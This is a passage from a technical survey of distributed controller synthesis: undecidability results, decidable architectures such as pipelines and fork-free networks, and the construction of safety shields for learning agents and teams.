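| 3 | 3 | second | second | equal outputs |
| 2 | 1 | second | first | a one configuration ahead |
| 3 | 2 | second | first | a one configuration ahead |

The processes satisfy every rule without simulating M beyond its second configuration. The step from request 2 to request 3 fails because, on request 2, b prints the second configuration if a also received request 2, but the first if a received request 3, so a no longer has to print the third configuration on request 3. Unless M halts within its first two configurations, the specification is realizable whether or not M halts, so deciding realizability no longer decides halting.

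If each process can read the other's input, each can compute everything the other will do. They then have the same information, so an algorithm can treat them as one controller.

Synthesis remains undecidable even when the two processes can read each other's outputs. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's proof, the environment also sends each process secret key bits. A process must flip an output bit whenever its key bit is 1, and the specification applies to the decoded output. A process that reads a 1 from the other cannot tell whether it encodes a 1 (with key 0) or a 0 (with key 1), so it learns nothing about the other's request. Finkbeiner and Schewe use a similar argument to extend the result to every architecture with an information fork, in which two processes each receive information from the environment that the other cannot deduce.

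The specification in these proofs compares outputs of different processes, but synthesis is undecidable even when each process has a requirement only on its own inputs and outputs. Muscholl describes this 2001 result by Madhusudan and Thiagarajan, in which a third process sends a number to each of the two printing processes, and the environment tells only the third process whether the numbers must be equal or differ by one.

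In a different model, each process runs at its own speed, and processes learn each other's full history whenever they synchronize. Whether synthesis is decidable in general for this model was still open in 2017, and Muscholl thought undecidability unlikely because the processes share so much information. *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (2021) proved that synthesis in this model is undecidable.

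### Searching for programs that may not exist

Finkbeiner and Schewe point out that a computer can still find a finite-state solution, if one exists, by simple enumeration. It goes through all combinations of programs, starting with the smallest, and uses a model checker to test each combination against the specification until one passes.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of states. A Mealy machine with n states, one input bit and one output bit has 2n combinations of state and input. Each combination allows n next states and two outputs, so there are (2n)²ⁿ machines. That is 256 machines with two states and 46,656 with three. For two processes with three states each, there are about 2.2 billion pairs to check.

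However, it needs to enumerate programs for only some of the processes. Once it has chosen a program for b, only a's program is unknown, and the methods for a single controller with partial information can decide whether a suitable one exists. Finkbeiner and Schewe suggest enumerating programs for just enough processes to make the remaining problem decidable.

If no solution exists, enumeration never ends. Many unrealizable specifications have simple refutations. For G(x ↔ v), for example, two plays with the same u and different v are enough. But no procedure can recognise every unrealizable specification. If one could, we could run it alongside the enumeration on the finite-state specification for a machine M. One of the two would eventually stop, and we could tell from which one whether M halts.

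Because the problem is undecidable, no computable function of the specification's length bounds the size of the smallest solution. If one did, searching all candidates up to that size would decide the problem. For a single controller, the smallest solution is at most doubly exponential in the specification's length.

If programs may have unlimited memory, no general procedure can even confirm all the realizable specifications. In Gastin's version of the proof, confirming that programs exist would confirm that M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every machine that runs forever.

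### Does the result reach safety properties?

Synthesis is also undecidable for safety properties, which are the properties shields enforce. In the version with numbered requests, a wrong symbol or a forbidden halting state appears at a definite step. The only difficult case is a process that prints an endless configuration, since every finite part of it could still belong to a correct one. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) solves this in a similar construction. Its format rule allows endless configurations, but the comparison with the other process's finite configuration excludes them. A finite automaton can then detect every violation after finitely many steps. If the halting state is also forbidden, two unlinked processes can satisfy this safety property exactly when M never halts.

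Their theorems concern simpler formulas, limited to certain temporal operators. In the table, P, Q, R and S are conditions on a single step, while ψ may also refer to later steps through X.

| Formula | Architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q → F ψ, with X not nested | Any | Decidable exactly when there is no information fork |
| Q ∧ G ψ | A star whose processes receive disjoint inputs | Decidable with exponential memory |
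| Q ∧ G ψ | Any with an information fork-meet | Undecidable, even without nested X |
| G P → (G Q ∧ G F R ∧ F S), with any number of goals R and S | Any | Decidable and NEXPTIME-complete |

The formula Q → F ψ contains a single "eventually" and cannot by itself check the outputs of two processes against a Turing machine M. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore have the environment run the checking automaton, in variables that neither process can read. The formula requires that eventually either the environment makes a mistake running the automaton, or a process prints the halting state before the automaton finds a violation. For two unlinked processes, the formula is realizable exactly when M halts.

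In a star with disjoint inputs, each process reads its inputs from the environment, receives nothing from the other processes, and shares no input variable with them. Processes a and b above form such a star, so synthesis for their architecture is decidable for the safety formulas Q ∧ G ψ, although it is undecidable for LTL.

This is because such a formula restricts only a window of k consecutive steps, where k depends on how deeply X is nested. If the system has m Boolean variables, there are at most 2^(km) different windows and 2^(2^(km)) sets of windows. For k = 2 and m = 4, there are at most 256 windows and 2²⁵⁶ sets.

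At each step, the processes can produce a certain set of windows. Only finitely many such sets exist, so one must occur at two different steps. From the later step on, the processes can repeat what they did after the earlier one. Because the inputs are disjoint, every history of a can occur together with every history of b, so this repetition creates no new combination that could violate the formula. Bounded memory is therefore enough, and an algorithm can search all programs up to the bound.

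An information fork-meet adds a third process, c, which reads both u and v. Although c has more information than the other two, it makes the problem harder. It can compute x and y from the inputs and the other two programs, so it can run the checking automaton in its own output variables. The formula then only has to check c's record one step at a time, and the formula is realizable exactly when M never halts. If the programs must be finite-state, the formula is realizable exactly when M runs forever on a limited stretch of tape, which is also undecidable. The theorems don't establish whether synthesis is decidable for safety formulas on architectures that have a fork but are neither fork-meets nor such stars.

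For formulas without X, synthesis is decidable for every architecture, because each goal can have its own table mapping current inputs to outputs. Suppose two processes each control a traffic light at a crossing. The lights must never both be green, and each must be green infinitely often. One pair of tables makes only the first light green, and another makes only the second green. The processes share a clock, so they can alternate between the two pairs without exchanging messages.

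NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer could guess and then check in exponential time. Here the computer guesses the tables, which have 2ᵐ rows for a process with m input bits. To show that the problem is as hard as any in this class, Chatterjee and colleagues use formulas that specify which inputs each output may depend on. The two-bit game from Muscholl has this form: for all u and v, there must be an x that depends only on u and a y that depends only on v such that x = v or y = u.

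Neither decidable fragment covers a typical shielding problem, in which safety depends on positions that change with every action. A formula without X cannot express how a position changes from one step to the next. A formula Q ∧ G ψ can, but an assumption in it that the environment follows the laws of motion can cover only a few steps at a time, not the whole play. The environment could therefore report an impossible position first and then obey the laws until the crash. Shields for teams rely on other restrictions, such as full observability or a local safety property, which holds for the whole system whenever it holds inside every communication group.

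### Decentralised decision processes

Planning with probabilities has a related difficulty. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process describes a team of agents with a common reward. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action, and the joint action determines the reward and the probabilities of the next states. Each agent's policy maps the history of its own observations to an action. The question is whether some combination of policies earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps.

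With a fixed number of steps, the number of policies is finite, so the problem is decidable. But that number can be very large. If an agent acts five times, starting before it has observed anything, and there are two possible observations per step, it needs an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories. With two actions to choose from, it has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion, and two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies.

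Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents if T is at most the number of states. For one agent, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that polynomial memory is enough to solve it. The 2002 proof uses a cross-check much like Pnueli and Rosner's. Each of two agents learns one position in an exponentially large grid and must name a tile for it. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be too, and if the positions are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. Since neither agent learns the other's position, they can be sure of passing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

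Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that even the single-agent problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. The comparison with temporal synthesis is imperfect, because temporal synthesis is decidable for a single controller with partial information and becomes undecidable when a second is added.

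## Which patterns of information and communication make synthesis decidable?

As the previous section noted, an algorithm can treat two controllers as one if they have the same information. Synthesis is also decidable in some cases where agents know different things, for example if each agent knows everything that the next one knows, or if messages arrive often enough.

### Agents that all see the same state

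If every agent sees the complete current state at every step, an algorithm can compute one strategy for the whole team, as if a single controller chose the joint action. Each agent gets a copy of this strategy, looks up the joint action at every step and carries out its own part.

For example, two robots arrive at opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for only one. If each follows the rule "enter if the doorway is empty", both enter. A joint strategy might instead choose "robot 1 enters, robot 2 waits" in this state. Each robot runs a copy of that strategy and gets the same answer, so robot 2 waits without a message.

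The copies agree only if they are deterministic, start in the same state and read the same inputs at every step. Both robots might enter if each tossed its own coin to decide who goes first, or if robot 2 missed a sensor reading. The robots don't have to observe each other's actions, because each copy also computes what the other robot will do.

Finkbeiner and Schewe prove that merging any group of processes with the same information about the environment into one process doesn't change whether a specification is realizable, even if the processes read different variables. In *Distributed Games*, Mohalik and Walukiewicz merge two players whenever each can deduce the whole state of the game from its own observations.

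In one of their games, player 1 has to match a signal that only player 2 sees. Players acting separately lose this game for the same reason that no programs satisfy G(x ↔ v) above. But if the signals alternate in a fixed order, player 1 can win by counting. More generally, if the environment has no choices, the players can work out the whole play in advance, so they can win separately whenever a central controller can win.

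Treating the team as one controller makes the problem decidable, but the game can be very large. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, almost ten million. The method also depends on a strategy that picks one joint action at every step. A shield leaves several actions open, so separate shields can allow actions that conflict with each other, even when every shield sees the full state.

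### Pipelines

In a pipeline, only the first process reads the environment's inputs, and each process sends messages only to the next. For example, in a column of three trucks, the first truck's controller reads the road sensors and sends a signal to the second, which sends a signal to the third. The first controller can run copies of the other two programs, because their inputs depend only on what it sends. The second can run a copy of the third's program in the same way, but its only information about the road comes from the first controller's signals.

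Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that synthesis is decidable for pipelines. Finkbeiner and Schewe's later algorithm also covers pipelines. It removes the processes one at a time, starting with the best informed. The algorithm represents a strategy as an infinite tree, with a branch for every input history and an output at every node, and uses automata that read such trees.

1. The first automaton accepts the joint strategies of all three trucks that satisfy the specification, as if every truck could read the road sensors.
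2. The algorithm removes the first truck. The new automaton accepts a joint strategy for the other two exactly if the first truck has a strategy that completes it.
3. The algorithm keeps only strategies that depend on what the second truck can observe, and then removes the second truck in the same way.
4. It checks whether the last automaton accepts any strategy for the third truck. If so, it fixes one and works backwards to find strategies for the second and the first.

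To remove a truck, the automaton has to guess that truck's outputs, but several copies of the automaton may read the same branch and guess different outputs. The algorithm therefore first converts it into an automaton that sends only one copy along each branch. This conversion can make the automaton exponentially larger, and the algorithm has to repeat it for every process.

For specifications in the μ-calculus, another temporal logic, the algorithm takes n-fold exponential time for n processes. Translating an LTL formula adds one more exponential, which gives the known doubly exponential time for a single process. Starting from 1, applying 2^x four times gives 65,536, and applying it a fifth time gives a number with 19,729 digits.

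The problem is nonelementary, meaning that the number of exponentials grows with the pipeline and no fixed number is enough for all pipelines. No algorithm can avoid this growth because of lower bounds that Mohalik and Walukiewicz trace to earlier work by Peterson and Reif on games with several players.

### The information fork

Finkbeiner and Schewe proved in 2005 that synthesis for synchronous systems is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information fork. In a synchronous system, all processes take their steps together.

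Two processes p and q form a fork if the environment can send each of them information that the other cannot deduce. More precisely, let V be a set of variables that neither p nor q reads, and let R contain the environment and other processes that it can reach through variables in V alone. Then p and q form a fork if some member of R sends p a variable that q does not read, and some member of R sends q a variable that p does not read.

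In the rings below, only process 1 reads the environment's input, and every process broadcasts one variable to both its neighbours.

| Architecture | Fork? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The environment sends u only to a, and v only to b | Yes | Neither process can deduce the other's input |
| The environment sends u to a and b, and v only to b | No | b can deduce everything that a knows |
| Pipeline | No | Each process can deduce what all later ones know |
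| Ring of four | No | Processes 2 and 4 read the same broadcasts, and can deduce everything that process 3 receives |
| Ring of five | Yes | Processes 3 and 4 can receive different secrets |

In the ring of five, process 1 broadcasts a message from the environment to processes 2 and 5. Process 2 passes one half of it to process 3, and process 5 passes the other half to process 4. Process 3 cannot read process 5's broadcast, nor can process 4 read process 2's. Processes 3 and 4 are neighbours and could exchange what they have received, but the specification can require them to encrypt their broadcasts, as in the proof with secret key bits. In the ring of four, process 3 reads the broadcasts of both 2 and 4, so the environment cannot split its message in this way.

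Only processes with unknown programs count when checking for forks. If an engineer writes the program for process 3 by hand, the ring of five has no fork and an algorithm can synthesise the other four programs. Checking for forks takes time at most proportional to n²·v for n processes and v variables, so finding out whether an architecture is decidable is much easier than solving a synthesis problem on it.

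For architectures without a fork, the algorithm first simplifies the network. It merges processes with equal information and absorbs those with known programs. It also deletes every link from a less informed process to a better informed one, because the recipient can predict those messages. The remaining processes are strictly ordered by how much information they have, so the algorithm can remove them one by one as in a pipeline.

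The theorem allows the specification to restrict messages between processes, as well as inputs and outputs. Gastin and Sznajder (2012), in *Fair Synthesis for Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, point out that the criterion holds only for such specifications. If a specification can restrict only the system's external inputs and outputs, it cannot prevent processes from forwarding their inputs or require them to encrypt messages, and synthesis becomes decidable for more architectures. They consider this restriction natural because engineers usually care about what a system does, not how its parts communicate.

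### Processes that share their past when they meet

The links discussed so far carry a fixed number of bits per step. In the earlier model, processes instead share their full histories whenever they synchronize. Researchers describe this model with a Zielonka automaton, which consists of several finite automata without a common clock. An action may belong to one process or to several, and a shared action happens only when all the processes it belongs to take part. A process's causal past consists of the events it has taken part in or learned about through shared actions.

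The environment chooses the uncontrollable actions. Each process decides from its causal past which controllable actions to allow, and a shared controllable action can happen only if every participant allows it.

*Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* uses two processes, L and R, to show why allowing several actions at once can help. The environment gives L either signal a or b, which R cannot see. L and R can then meet through action A or B. After signal a, action A lets L finish and action B sends it back to the start. After signal b, the effects are reversed. If R allows only one action, the environment can always choose the signal for which that action sends L back, so the processes may never finish. If R allows both, L chooses the one that lets it finish. R learns from the meeting that L has finished, so R can finish too.

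Genest, Gimbert and colleagues proved in *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) that synthesis is decidable if the communication graph, which links two processes whenever they share an action, has no cycles. The result applies when each process must reach one of its final states, at most two processes take part in any action, and every uncontrollable action belongs to a single process.

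The algorithm takes l-fold exponential time, where l is the height of the tree, and the researchers also prove a matching lower bound. Synthesis for a server with any number of clients therefore takes single-exponential time, because adding clients does not change the tree's height. In Pnueli and Rosner's model, synthesis for the same server and clients is undecidable, because each of them receives its own inputs from the environment.

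The undecidability proof for general communication graphs uses six processes that only have to reach their final states. Synthesis is decidable for four processes, and neither result covers five. It is also decidable if only one process has controllable actions, or if the processes communicate regularly enough that each can miss only a bounded amount of information about any process it will communicate with again.

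### Links that change from round to round

Real networks lose messages, so the available links can change while the system runs. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* considers two processes, a and b, that exchange messages in rounds. In each round, the environment delivers both messages, only a's, only b's or neither, choosing from a list of allowed cases. Every message carries the sender's whole history. Both processes also learn which messages arrived, which some communication buses make possible through direct acknowledgements.

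Synthesis is decidable exactly when the list of possible cases excludes the one in which both messages are lost. If the list includes that case, a specification can begin with "if every message is lost" and continue with Pnueli and Rosner's requirements for two unlinked processes, for which synthesis is undecidable.

Two processes, a and b, can sometimes coordinate their outputs with one message delivery per round. In one example, each process reads one bit and writes one bit per round. Their outputs must be equal in every round, and both must write 1 infinitely often if and only if both read 1 in the same round infinitely often. If only b's messages ever arrive, b receives no information about a's inputs, so no solution exists. If messages arrive in each direction infinitely often, the processes can group consecutive rounds with the same delivery direction into blocks. They write 1 only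 in the first round of a block, and only if both read 1 in the same round of the previous block.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input of b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Message that arrives | b's | b's | a's | a's | b's | b's | a's |
| Output of both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In round 3, a already has b's inputs from rounds 1 and 2, and b receives a message containing a's inputs from those rounds. Both processes therefore know that they both read 1 in round 2. They also know that the direction has just changed, so both write 1.

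Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* that researchers extended this result in 2022. With acknowledgements, the environment may sometimes lose both messages in a round, and synthesis is decidable exactly when the number of consecutive rounds in which this happens has a fixed bound. This condition applies to every restriction on deliveries that a finite automaton can describe.

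Bollig and colleagues then drop the acknowledgements. Synthesis becomes undecidable, even if at least one message arrives in every round and every message carries the sender's whole history. After one round, the possible cases are:

| Messages that arrive | What a observes | What b observes |
|---|---|---|
| Only a's | Nothing from b | a's message |
| Both | b's message | a's message |
| Only b's | b's message | Nothing from a |

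Process b cannot tell the first two cases apart, and process a cannot tell the last two apart. The three cases form a chain in which neighbouring cases look the same to one of the processes. After r rounds, the chain contains 3ʳ possible delivery histories.

The proof uses this chain as unlimited memory. The processes' outputs mark some of the histories, and marking a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of them represents the number c. After two rounds there are nine histories, so marking all nine means 0, marking three means 1 and marking one means 2. Each further round splits every history into three. To keep the value 1, the processes must then mark nine of the 27 new histories, and to raise it to 2, only three.

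An LTL formula can compare the two processes' outputs only within a single history. But neighbouring histories look the same to one of the processes, which must therefore give the same output in both, so these comparisons constrain the whole chain of histories. The processes can use this to store two numbers, which is enough to simulate a Turing machine.

Bollig and colleagues also show that synthesis without acknowledgements is decidable exactly when the restrictions on deliveries ensure that, after every possible history, the two processes can reach consensus within some fixed number of rounds. Consensus means that both choose the same value, one of the values they started with.

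With acknowledgements and at least one delivery per round, one round is enough because both processes can choose a's value if a's message arrived, and b's value otherwise. Without acknowledgements, a cannot apply this rule because it cannot determine whether its message arrived. One round is still enough if a's messages always arrive, because both processes can then choose a's value.

### Processes without a common clock

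Schewe and Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Asynchronous Systems*, consider processes that communicate through shared variables while a scheduler decides which of them take the next step. A reader misses a value if the writer moves twice before the reader does, and reads the same value twice if it moves twice before the writer does. Synthesis in this setting is decidable exactly when at most one program is unknown, so it is undecidable even for a pipeline with two unknown programs.

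Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Given a numbered list of word pairs, the problem asks whether some sequence of numbers produces the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bc, c), the sequence 1, 2 produces "abc" both times.

One process must print the numbers and another must print the text, each starting at the beginning. Under one schedule, the second process prints "a" alongside number 1 and "bc" alongside number 2. Under another, it prints "ab" alongside number 1 and "c" alongside number 2. Both processes read only zeros, so neither can tell which schedule is in use, and each must print the same sequence under both. The specification checks the first words under one schedule and the second words under the other, so it is realizable exactly when the correspondence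 problem has a solution.

This result and the one for trees both concern processes without a common clock, but their assumptions differ. In a Zielonka automaton, processes share their causal past, and the order of two independent actions makes no difference. Gastin and Sznajder explain that Schewe and Finkbeiner's specifications can accept parallel actions in one order and reject the same actions in another.

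Gastin and Sznajder propose a model that excludes such specifications. The sender alone decides when to send a signal, and the recipient always receives it. A specification can mention only external inputs and outputs, and it cannot require an order between events on different processes unless one can influence the other. It also applies only to fair runs, in which the scheduler never permanently excludes a process. Synthesis is then decidable whenever every process can send information to every other, directly or through intermediaries, even though processes have only their local histories and the signals they receive, and don't automatically exchange their causal pasts.

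### Searching for small programs

When a problem is undecidable or takes too much computation to solve, an engineer can still search for small programs. The bounded synthesis method described earlier extends to several processes. The engineer fixes the number of states for each process, and a constraint solver searches for all the programs together. Each program's next state and output may depend only on its own state and inputs.

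For the two traffic lights described earlier, one state each is not enough. A program with one state gives the same output at every step if its input never changes, so its light would be always green or never green. Two states per light are enough, because the lights can take turns.

The combined machine grows quickly with the number of processes. Five programs with four states each have 4⁵ = 1024 combined states, and the solver must also pair these with the states of the specification's automaton. If the solver finds no solution, larger programs may still satisfy the specification.

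*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes how to put the architecture into the specification. LTL refers to one trace at a time, so it cannot express that process b has no access to u. HyperLTL extends LTL to compare several traces, so it can require that b's outputs agree on any two traces for as long as b's inputs agree. A HyperLTL synthesis tool can then handle the requirements and the architecture together. The problem is still undecidable in general, because HyperLTL synthesis includes distributed synthesis as a special case.

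Another approach lets processes change their communication links while they run. *On Reconfigurable Bisimulation, with an Application to the Distributed Synthesis Problem* (2025) starts from a central controller, splits it into such processes, and then removes unnecessary interactions. The resulting programs together behave like the central controller, and each is no larger than it. This avoids undecidability because the processes can connect whenever they need information, but a system with fixed wiring or unreliable radio may not be able to provide those connections.

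### Dividing a specification between processes

Engineers can also give every process its own specification and synthesise the programs separately. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, give a rule for doing this with any architecture, including those with forks. To show that n processes can satisfy a specification ψ, the engineer writes formulas φ₁, …, φₙ such that

- φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ implies ψ, and
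- each process i has a program that guarantees φᵢ whatever the other unknown programs do.

An algorithm can check both conditions because each check involves at most one unknown program. Suppose two processes share a printer, and a known arbiter program grants access to only one of them at a time. Each process can guarantee that it prints only when it has the grant, and together with the arbiter these two guarantees ensure that the processes never print at the same time. Neither process can guarantee this alone, because the other might print without permission.

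The guarantees must not be circular. Suppose each process guaranteed only that it respects the grants if the other process does. Both could then print without permission and neither would break its guarantee, because the condition would be false for both.

If programs for ψ exist, suitable formulas exist, because φᵢ can describe the program for process i in full. But the engineer has to find them. No algorithm can always either find suitable formulas or report that there are none, because such an algorithm would decide distributed synthesis, which is undecidable in general.

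Later work states such guarantees as contracts. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. If a behaviour satisfies the assumption A, it must also satisfy the guarantee G. The definition then adds every behaviour outside A to G, since the contract requires nothing of those. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so any program that fulfils the first also fulfils the second. Two contracts combine into one with

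G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G).

In the two-car example, the front car's contract assumes nothing and guarantees that the car never loses more than one unit of speed per step. The rear car's contract assumes this gentle braking and guarantees that the cars never touch. The combined guarantee G is gentle braking without a collision. The combined assumption contains all behaviours with gentle braking, which form A₁ ∩ A₂, and all behaviours without it, because they lie outside G. It therefore contains every behaviour, so the two cars together need no assumption.

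An engineer can now synthesise each controller in its own game. In the earlier game, where the front car could stop instantly, the rear car needed a gap of 4 at speed 3. If both cars drive at speed 3 and the front car brakes gently, a gap of 1 is enough, because whenever the front car slows down, the rear car can slow down by the same amount in the same step.

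## How is a shield built when one component sees every agent?

If one shield reads the state of every agent and can change every action, the undecidability results do not apply. An engineer can solve a single safety game and build the shield from its winning region. The construction is the same for one agent as for a team, but easiest to follow for a single car.

### From winning region to shield

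A controller needs only one winning move in each state, but a shield should leave as many choices open as possible. It therefore allows every action that keeps the play inside the winning region W. If δ(s, i, o) is again the state that follows s under input i and output o, the allowed actions are

Allowed(s, i) = { o : δ(s, i, o) ∈ W }.

In the car game, W contains the states with g ≥ 1 + v(v − 1)/2, where g is the gap and v is the rear car's speed. Suppose the gap is 4, the speed is 2 and the front car stands still. The rear car can change its speed by at most 1, so its next speed can be 1, 2 or 3.

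| New speed | Next state | Smallest gap in W at that speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,1) | 1 | allowed |
| 2 | (2,2) | 2 | allowed |
| 3 | (1,3) | 4 | blocked |

Speed 3 causes no collision in this step, because the cars end up in neighboring cells. But from (1,3) the rear car can slow only to 2, so it hits the front car one step later. A monitor that checked only for immediate collisions would allow speed 3 and leave the rear car with no safe action.

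Which speeds the shield can allow also depends on how far the front car moves. If the front car advances three cells in the same step, speed 3 leads from (4,2) to (4,3), which is in W. A shield that must act before it observes the front car's move can allow only speeds that are safe even if the front car stops.

This shield is correct because, for every state in W and every input, some answer leads to a state in W. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty, and the play never leaves W.

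The shield also interferes minimally. Every action it blocks leads to a state outside W, so any shield that allowed the action would fail against some behaviour of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for probabilistic environments. For each blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action can lead to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards.

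A shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model used to build it. If real front cars always braked gently, speed 3 might be harmless at a gap of 4, but a shield built for a front car that can stop instantly would still block that speed.

A worst-case model can also leave no possible shield, because the starting state lies outside W. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) gives the example of the original Pac-Man game, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Könighofer instead observes how each ghost usually moves and builds a shield from the resulting probabilities. This shield guarantees a limit on the risk of being caught but does not eliminate it.

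### Properties that depend on the past

Whether an action is safe can depend on earlier actions as well as on the current physical state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres, gains between 1 and 2 litres per second while its valve is open, and loses up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch.

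The engineer describes this problem with two automata. The specification automaton records how long ago the valve switched and detects violations. The environment abstraction describes how the water level may change and leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use. Each state of the safety game combines one state from each automaton, which gives 602 game states for the tank.

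The resulting shield never lets the valve open above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain. Both thresholds follow from solving the game, so the engineer did not have to work them out.

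### Restricting a choice or correcting it

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it is placed before the learner and post-posed if it is placed after. At (4,2), a preemptive shield sends the learner the list of allowed speeds, {1, 2}, while a post-posed shield lets speeds 1 and 2 pass and replaces speed 3 with one of them.

Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region, but they suit different controllers. A preemptive shield needs a controller that can choose from a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield also works with a controller that has no information about the shield, so an engineer can add it after training.

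A post-posed shield has to select a replacement when the controller's action is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield use any fixed safe action or choose from a ranking that the controller submits. If the car's speeds are ranked 3, 2, 1 and speed 3 is unsafe, the shield executes speed 2, the highest-ranked safe choice. If every action in the ranking is unsafe, the shield selects a safe action from outside it.

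### How long a correction lasts

The choice of replacement matters more if the controller receives no feedback that the shield has corrected its output. The original shields of Bloem and colleagues correct the outputs of hardware designs, which receive no such feedback and continue as if their own output had taken effect, so one mistake can lead to several corrections.

The traffic-light example also requires both lights to be red before the green light passes from one road to the other. Suppose a faulty controller skips this red phase when it switches from the farm road to the highway. The table shows which road has a green light.

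| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's output | farm road | highway | highway | highway |
| Shield that turns both lights red | farm road | neither | highway | highway |
| Shield that keeps the farm road green | farm road | farm road | neither | highway |

Both shields enforce the rules. The one that turns both lights red makes one correction, while the one that keeps the farm road green makes two, because the red phase still has to follow.

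A k-stabilizing shield deviates from the controller for at most k steps in a row after a violation, including the step of the violation. The shield that turns both lights red is 1-stabilizing. Bloem and colleagues assume that violations are rare. If another occurs during recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations.

To recognise another violation after the first, the shield has to track which outputs could have been correct. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller then turns both lights green. The correct output could have been green for the farm road only or red for both, so the shield continues from both possibilities. If the controller next gives only the highway a green light, the shield does not count this as a new mistake, because it is allowed after both lights are red.

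This tracking uses sets of states, as in the construction for a controller with limited sensors, so the game can grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification. The synthesis tool starts at k = 1 and increases k until it finds a shield. Bloem and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of properties for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Synthesis took between 0.1 seconds and four minutes for six of them and more than an hour for the other three. The number of states alone does not explain the differences. Of two specifications with 12 states and three inputs, one with three outputs took 0.1 seconds, while one with seven outputs did not finish within the hour.

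For some properties, no finite k is enough. In an example adapted from Bloem and colleagues, a machine must put all its parts into the left bin or all of them into the right bin. If the controller first selects both bins at once, the shield has to pick one. The controller may then select the other bin forever, and the shield has to override it at every step.

Admissible shields, a later variant, can also handle such properties. Wherever the recovery period can be bounded, an admissible shield achieves the smallest bound. Where it can't, the shield picks a correction that ends the deviation as soon as possible if the controller's next outputs are compatible with it. In the sorting example, the shield may pick either bin, and the deviation ends at the next step if the controller selects the same bin. The property holds throughout, but the length of the deviation is uncertain.

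### Shields for learning agents

A learner that reads the real state at every step does not need this kind of recovery. If the shield at (4,2) replaces speed 3 with speed 2, the learner next observes (2,2) and chooses from there. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues therefore track only the actions the agent carried out, not those it may have intended.

Learning raises a different question, which is how the agent should update its policy after a correction. Suppose it chose speed 3, the shield executed speed 2, and the car then received a reward. The agent can use this reward to update its estimate for speed 2. For speed 3, Alshiekh and colleagues propose two options:

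- The agent records a penalty for speed 3. It learns to avoid the action without ever having a collision, but the final policy may still contain other unsafe actions.
- The agent credits speed 3 with the reward as well. Speed 3 then looks as good as speed 2 in this state, so the final policy may select it and rely on the shield to replace it.

With either option, the shield has to stay active after training.

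A learning algorithm can still converge under a shield. With a preemptive shield, the agent faces an ordinary decision process with fewer actions, where each state combines the environment's state with the shield's. An algorithm that converges on all such processes converges on this one. The same argument covers post-posed shields if the rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time. The agent must be able to read the shield's state, unless the property concerns only single states and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction, as in the car game.

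In the experiments, synthesis never took longer than two seconds. One test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The learner received only the screen images, while the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shield had to make the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out and prevent it from surfacing too early without any divers. The shielded learner never broke these rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. The size of the learner's neural network did not affect how much computation synthesis needed, because the shield's game contained only the few quantities that the rules mention.

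In a grid world with a moving opponent, a shielded agent learned the shortest route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected. With a single proposed action or with penalties, it learned a longer route. All the shielded versions were safe, so the shield's guarantee does not depend on these choices, but the quality of the final policy can.

### One shield for a team

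*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) avoids distributed synthesis by attaching one shield to the outputs of all agents. The agents cannot read each other's outputs, but the shield reads all inputs and outputs and returns a joint action. The engineer only has to synthesise the shield, so the methods for a single controller apply.

The shield is post-posed because it has to receive every agent's choice and return its corrections before any agent acts. A list of allowed joint actions would be less useful, since each agent chooses only its own part of the joint action.

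Unlike a shield for one controller, a shield for a team also has to decide whom to correct. If two drones fly towards the same charging station, stopping either one prevents the collision. Bharadwaj and colleagues let the engineer assign a cost to every correction. Leaving the joint action unchanged costs nothing, and every change has a positive cost. They describe two standard cost functions:

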